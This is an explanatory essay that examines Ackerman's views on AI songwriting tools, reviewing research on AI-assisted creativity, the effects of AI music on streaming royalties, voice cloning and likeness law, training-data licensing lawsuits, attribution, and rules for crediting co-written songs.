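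Cheatley and colleagues also write that ALYSIA's users often become more independent, editing more of its suggestions and eventually entering their own. They give no data for this, and their three participants each made one song with a researcher present. A later journal article, *Musical Creativity Support Tools for Bereavement Support*, again tested ALYSIA as a form of therapy.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether using LyricStudio makes people better at writing lyrics without it. It wouldn't be hard to run one. WaveAI could give the product to half of a group of new writers for two months, then have everyone write a lyric on paper. Judges who don't know which writers used LyricStudio would then score the lyrics.

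Researchers have run experiments like this with other AI tools, and the results are mixed. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Vincentius, Jordan and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 people one of two kinds of task: thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, or finding a word that connects three others. Some had a chatbot that supplied answers, some had one that coached them, and some worked alone. Then everyone did a final round without help. The chatbots could raise performance while people had them, but the people who had worked alone tended to do better in the final round. This was true even in comparison with people who had used the coach, the chatbot most like Ackerman's teacher.

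*When ChatGPT is Gone* (Liu, Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer experiment with 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks over five days. Those students' work was more creative while they had ChatGPT. When they worked without it on day 7 and again on day 30, their scores were back at their starting level, but their ideas remained more alike.

The best evidence for Ackerman comes from a study of cover letters, which found that writing with AI can make someone better at writing alone. In *Learning Not Cheating*, Lira, Rogers, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) had people practise writing cover letters with or without AI, then tested everyone a day later without it. Those who had practised with AI improved more, by 0.4 standard deviations, despite putting in less effort.

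Their second experiment gives her less support. People who practised with the AI again did better than people who practised alone, but no better than people who had only seen a finished letter by the AI and couldn't edit it. People seem to have learned from good examples, and having control added no measurable benefit. Berklee Online's *How Song Lyrics Generators Can Inspire Ideas Without Replacing Songwriting Craft* similarly recommends that songwriters see how a generator handles country music, then listen to the songs its output resembles. If lyrics work like cover letters, the chatbot that writes the whole December song at once might teach a beginner as much as LyricStudio does. But lyrics may well work differently, because a cover letter has a standard form to learn, while a song is supposed to sound like its writer.

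Writers who share a tool may start to sound like each other. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could get up to five ideas from GPT-4, and readers rated their stories 8.1% more novel than those of people who had no AI ideas. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another. These writers were free to ignore the ideas and wrote every sentence themselves, so being in control didn't prevent the similarity.

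The choice of model might affect how similar people's work becomes when they write with AI. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays with a tool that, like LyricStudio, offered suggestions they could accept, edit or reject. Essays became more alike when the suggestions came from a model that had been through alignment training, but not when they came from the base model without it. The similarity came from the text the aligned model contributed, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. This fits Ackerman's long-held view that a model for artists needs different priorities from a chatbot. WaveAI could compare songs by different LyricStudio users in the same way, but it doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

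## What does she think would protect artists' livelihoods and their hold on their own work?

Ackerman also wants rules on what AI companies may do, because a better writing tool doesn't help a musician who no longer gets bookings. How badly artists need such rules depends partly on how much income they have already lost to AI, and there is little good evidence on that.

### What AI has cost musicians so far

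In *Does Music Need a New Royalty for the AI Era?*, Drew cites worldwide collections for songwriters and publishers of €12.6 billion in 2024, up 7.2% on the year before. Drew also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that direct revenue from AI music will grow from about $400 million in 2025 to $2.1 billion by 2030. Neither figure shows what has happened to individual songwriters. Total collections can grow while most people's shares shrink, and the 2024 figure predates most of Suno's growth. The forecast covers what AI music will earn, not what singers and composers will lose.

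It is clearer how AI songs reduce human musicians' streaming income than by how much. Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) explains that streaming services pool their subscription revenue and divide a portion of it by all the plays on the platform. Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out on 100 million plays, or one cent each. If listeners add 10 million plays of AI songs and the pool stays the same, each play earns about 0.91 cents. Human musicians then lose about 9% of their income from the service, even if their songs are played as often as before.

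Krystle Delgado, an entertainment lawyer and independent artist, told Planet Money that AI music will eventually drown out human music by "simple math", and pointed to the tens of thousands of AI tracks appearing on streaming services. But payouts from the royalty pool depend on plays, so a track that nobody plays takes nothing from it. The AI band Velvet Sundown made headlines with a million plays on Spotify, which were worth about $3,500 at KQED's figure of roughly $0.0035 a stream.

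When AI songs lack listeners, fraudsters can use bots to play them. Michael Smith, of North Carolina, made hundreds of thousands of songs with AI and had bots play them billions of times. Streaming services paid him over $8 million before investigators caught him, according to The Next Web's *From AI deals to streaming fraud*. That loss can be counted, but it is little evidence of how many singers have lost bookings to song generators.

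### Regulating what the machine does

In a proposal she set out for Kunstig Kunst, Ackerman suggests setting aside for now how an AI works and treating it as a black box. She argues that we don't tell people how to learn, but we have plenty of rules about what they may do. A black-box rule would likewise limit what an AI may do, whatever data or method its makers used. Her rule would stop companies from offering imitations of an artist who hasn't agreed to it and doesn't share the revenue. It would also require AI to help people and not displace their jobs. She describes it as a temporary solution.

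Her reasons are practical. She says most people who tell companies how to build AI know little about building it, so they demand things that can't work, whereas anyone can see what a product does. She points out that OpenAI stopped using a voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson's and stopped inviting people to ask DALL-E for pictures in the style of a named artist. Such prompts harmed some artists, she said on The Entrepreneur's Road Podcast's *Maya's Melody to Millions*, because people couldn't find their original work among the copies.

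Both examples are more complicated than she suggests. OpenAI denied meaning to imitate Johansson, and by Ackerman's own account the voice belonged to somebody else who happened to sound like Johansson. A rule based only on the output could let a film star stop another actress from earning a living with her natural voice. As for images, in March 2025, a month after the interview, ChatGPT users filled social media with pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli.

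Ackerman also gets the law on human imitators wrong, or at least overstates it. She thinks it would be illegal to advertise that you write songs in the style of the Beatles. Copyright protects particular words, melodies and recordings, but it generally doesn't protect style. An interviewee in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Does copyright still matter in the age of AI* explains that if it did, Chuck Berry might own all of rock and roll. So Ackerman is asking for a stricter rule for machines than for people. She could defend that by pointing to scale, since no tribute songwriter can produce enough imitations to crowd out the Beatles. But then she couldn't also say that she only wants to treat machines like people.

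Voices have more protection. In 1988 a US appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial that used a soundalike, and in 2024 Tennessee added voices to its likeness law to address AI clones. McDermott (2026), in *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, reports that a Senate committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would create a federal right to one's voice and likeness. The bill still had to pass both chambers. It would require platforms to take down AI deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Writing for the group in *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy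 harms.

The bill is close to what Ackerman wants for voices, because it covers the replica rather than how the model was trained. It might help Murphy Campbell, an Appalachian folk singer who found AI covers of her songs on Spotify in January 2026, sung in a copy of her voice. She suspects somebody fed her YouTube performances into a cloning tool. Then someone calling themselves Murphy Rider filed ownership claims against several of her genuine videos. East Bay Express' *AI music tools challenge Bay Area musicians* reports that Campbell now shares revenue from her work with the distributor used to file the claims.

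A licence for training data would not have helped the artist whose voice was cloned. A rule aimed at AI companies wouldn't have helped much either because, as Ackerman notes, voice-cloning technology is open source, so people can use it without going through a company. The rule would have to cover the people who upload the clones and the platforms that host them.

Displacement seems much harder to forbid by law. With Xania Monet, Suno both helped a poet and did a band's work, and an outsider can't see inside the product to separate the two. A generator that sings in no particular person's voice would pass the imitation test but could still take a session singer's work. Ackerman told KQED, "Build tools that help us, not replace us." That is a clear demand to make of a company, but a court would struggle to apply it.

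### A dollar a song

Ackerman's main argument against concentrating on training data is that licensing would pay individual artists too little. If a company licenses a million books for a million dollars, she says, a dollar per book doesn't benefit any writer, but organisations with large catalogues do benefit. She thinks a powerful music model needs 10 or 20 million songs, and that no company can pay hundreds of dollars for each.

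The number of songs she assumes is realistic. The two largest catalogues of AI training music that The Atlantic published hold about 12 million and 9 million tracks, according to Gadget Review's *Millions of Copyrighted Songs Were Fed to AI Music Generators*. At $100 each, 10 million songs would cost $1 billion, which is more than Suno would earn from subscriptions in three years at the rate it reported in February 2026. At $1 each, a songwriter with 50 songs would get $50, while a company with a million songs would get $1 million.

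This assumes a single upfront payment, but a company could share its revenue instead. If Suno paid out 20% of $300 million in annual revenue, split equally across 10 million songs, each song would earn $6 a year and the songwriter with 50 songs would get $300. So Suno could afford to pay, but Ackerman is still right that most songwriters wouldn't notice much difference.

She was too pessimistic about what a fight over training data could achieve. Lawsuits have changed how at least two companies build their AI. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno the following month. In September 2026 Suno replaced its older models with new ones that it said it had retrained from scratch on music licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026).

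Sony Music and UMG are still suing Suno, which they accuse of finding a roundabout way to train its new models on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). Their second suit covers more than 60,000 recordings. In late October Suno asked the court to pause that suit until a judge in the first case rules on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). In Germany, Suno disagrees with a Munich ruling in its dispute with the collecting society GEMA and may appeal, according to Schwarzkopp's *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (2026).

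The threat of damages explains why companies settle. The labels originally sued for up to $150,000 a song. For 60,000 recordings, that would come to as much as $9 billion, well over Suno's $5.4 billion valuation. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. That was about $3,000 a book, far more than Ackerman's dollar, and at that price 10 million songs would cost $30 billion. The settlement covered past piracy and didn't license Anthropic to train on the books in future.

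Ackerman's prediction about who would get the money has largely held so far. Suno pays a share of its revenue to its partner labels, which decide how to divide it among artists, and the companies haven't disclosed the terms. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings for AI without paying or crediting the musicians. The labels have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that their labour agreement with the union doesn't cover pay for AI use. Tiffany Red, a songwriter who wrote "Replay" for Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked Planet Money what percentage of a settlement she would get if an AI company had used the song.

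A collective licence could partly bypass the labels. One body licenses a whole repertoire, collects the fees and pays each member. The Mechanical Licensing Collective already does this for streaming in the United States, and Drew reports that it distributed over $800 million in 2024. Streaming services can count how often people play each song, but there is no such count for a model trained on 10 million songs.

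### Can anyone trace a song to its sources?

Several companies promise to work out which recordings contributed to each AI song. Ackerman thinks this is "entirely unrealistic". She says a musician who loves Taylor Swift may name her as an influence when the real influence was something they heard as a small child. Brains hold no record of where their ideas come from, and Ackerman thinks models don't either. A system built to identify a song's sources "might as well be making up" the list, and people may accept it simply because they want an attribution.

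A song's influence should be easier to measure in a model than in a human brain. Engineers could in principle retrain a model without one song and see what changes, whereas nobody can raise a musician again without Taylor Swift's music. The difference between the two versions of the model would be the song's influence. Retraining millions of times would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the result. In one method, they adjust a trained model to unlearn the song it has just generated, then check which training recordings it now handles worse. Klay, a startup with licences from all three major labels, says it has an attribution system that will guide its payments, but it has given few details of how its model works.

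Even a perfect method might disappoint musicians. Removing one song out of 10 million will usually change very little, so an accurate calculation could spread the credit over a huge number of recordings and leave everyone with pennies again. A crude rule, such as paying by how often people stream the originals, would be less accurate, but musicians could at least check it.

It is easier to measure whether an output resembles an artist than to trace it to the artist's work. SoundPatrol, for example, analyses vocal identity and musical meaning to spot infringement in AI music. Such a tool can't show that a singer's recordings caused the resemblance, but Ackerman's rule against imitation depends only on what the result sounds like.

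### Renting out a voice

Ackerman thinks artists could earn more by licensing their voice or style. Grimes, for example, lets people make songs with her voice and takes half the royalties. Other artists might license their lyrical style but not their voice, or invent a new sound to license. Ackerman thinks big names could earn a lot this way, as could smaller artists with an unusual voice or style, but she stresses that licensing must be voluntary.

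This depends on her ban, because few people will pay for a style that anyone may imitate for free. She also has a commercial interest here. She told The Entrepreneur's Road Podcast that WaveAI's technology can capture aspects of a songwriter's style beyond the voice. Grimes was famous before she offered her voice, whereas a session singer's customers are more likely to want any good voice.

An artist who licenses her voice can later withdraw it, because the company can switch it off. Withdrawing songs from a training set is harder. The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn’t* warns musicians that songs they withdraw may stay in the model until the next retraining if the contract only requires the company to retrain twice a year.

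### Who wrote the song?

Artists also need to know whether they can claim royalties on songs they write with AI. Steinar Jeffs, the Kunstig Kunst host, asked Ackerman about new guidelines from TONO, the Norwegian society that manages composers' and songwriters' rights. As he described them, the guidelines don't allow anyone to register a song made entirely by AI. If a person and an AI make a song together, the person registers their own part and the rest goes to an entry called TONO AI.

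Ackerman thought this better than most such rules because it recognises co-creation, but she objected that people who really collaborate can't say who did what. One small idea may be the most important thing in the song, and if you ask three collaborators for their percentages, the total usually comes to more than 100. Keeping count would also get in the way of the writing. Jeffs said that musicians he works with avoid this by agreeing on equal shares beforehand, and that he doesn't give his guitar a writing credit. Ackerman agreed that society should treat AI as a tool and trust artists, and on the earlier podcast she had said more bluntly, "Just give the person the copyright."

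She is right about a lyric that someone has written line by line with LyricStudio. But TONO's rule suits Xania Monet well, since Jones wrote the words and Suno made the music. Ackerman concedes that the split is easy when the machine does one well-defined job. The split is harder to make for someone like the bereaved man who took every line of his song from ALYSIA. He chose the lines because they expressed his grief, and a strict reading of the rule might leave him with no share of the lyrics.

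Trusting everyone also has a drawback. The AI Musicpreneur, a newsletter, reports that Suno users generate 7 million songs a day. Ackerman expects laziness to show in the quality, but royalties go to whatever gets played, and Michael Smith's songs didn't have to be good to earn them. Her rule would also be convenient for WaveAI, whose customers would have less reason to use LyricStudio if they had to give up part of their royalties.

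### What other musicians want instead

Kaila Love, a hip-hop artist and tech educator from Richmond, California, would use AI for the business side of music but not for performance. She calls AI artists "fake clones". Her company, Goalgetters AI, makes press kits and marketing pages for musicians. For her own music, she offered fans a free song for signing up, then her whole digital catalogue for $5. One $5 sale earns about as much as 1,400 Spotify streams, and she says she made far more this way than she would have from streaming. Like Ackerman, though, she is describing a product she sells.

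Kadhja Bonet wants musicians to leave big tech altogether. She has taken her music off Spotify and favours cooperatives such as Subvert, a platform modelled on Bandcamp that its members own and artists govern democratically. A cooperative can exclude AI songs from its payments without waiting for Congress. But it can't easily attract Spotify's audience, so this may work best for artists whose fans will follow them.

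Joey La Neve DeFrancesco told KQED that what matters is who owns technology and how they use it. "Our position is not that technology itself is bad," he said. His group worked with Representative Rashida Tlaib on the Living Wage for Musicians Act, a bill that would create a new streaming royalty and pay it only to human creators. This has a big advantage over licensing because nobody has to trace an AI song to its sources. It would also help musicians whom no one has imitated. But someone would still have to decide whether Jones counts as a human creator, which again requires working out who did what.

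Rights holders want AI companies to ask permission before training on their work. John Phelan, head of the International Confederation of Music Publishers, calls unlicensed training "the largest IP theft in human history". Ackerman replies that a fight over copyright mostly helps Sony, Universal and Warner, who own most of the copyrights. That is a good reason to distrust the labels, but independent artists want consent too. Delgado is co-leading a class action against Suno and Udio, and independent musicians sued Google over its music generators in March 2026. Ron Gubitz of the Music Artists Coalition says his members are "not anti-AI" and want clear terms, consent and compensation. The legal scholar Mantegna takes those concerns seriously but, like Ackerman, doubts that copyright is the right way to address them.

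Requiring consent before training also covers a harm that the black-box rule misses. Listeners have compared Xania Monet to the R&B singers Keyshia Cole and K. Michelle, who spent years training their voices. If Monet doesn't copy either of them closely enough to count as an imitation, Ackerman's rule gives them no say and no money, even if their records helped train Suno to sing R&B. A consent requirement would let them refuse a licence, though accepting one might earn them only a few dollars.
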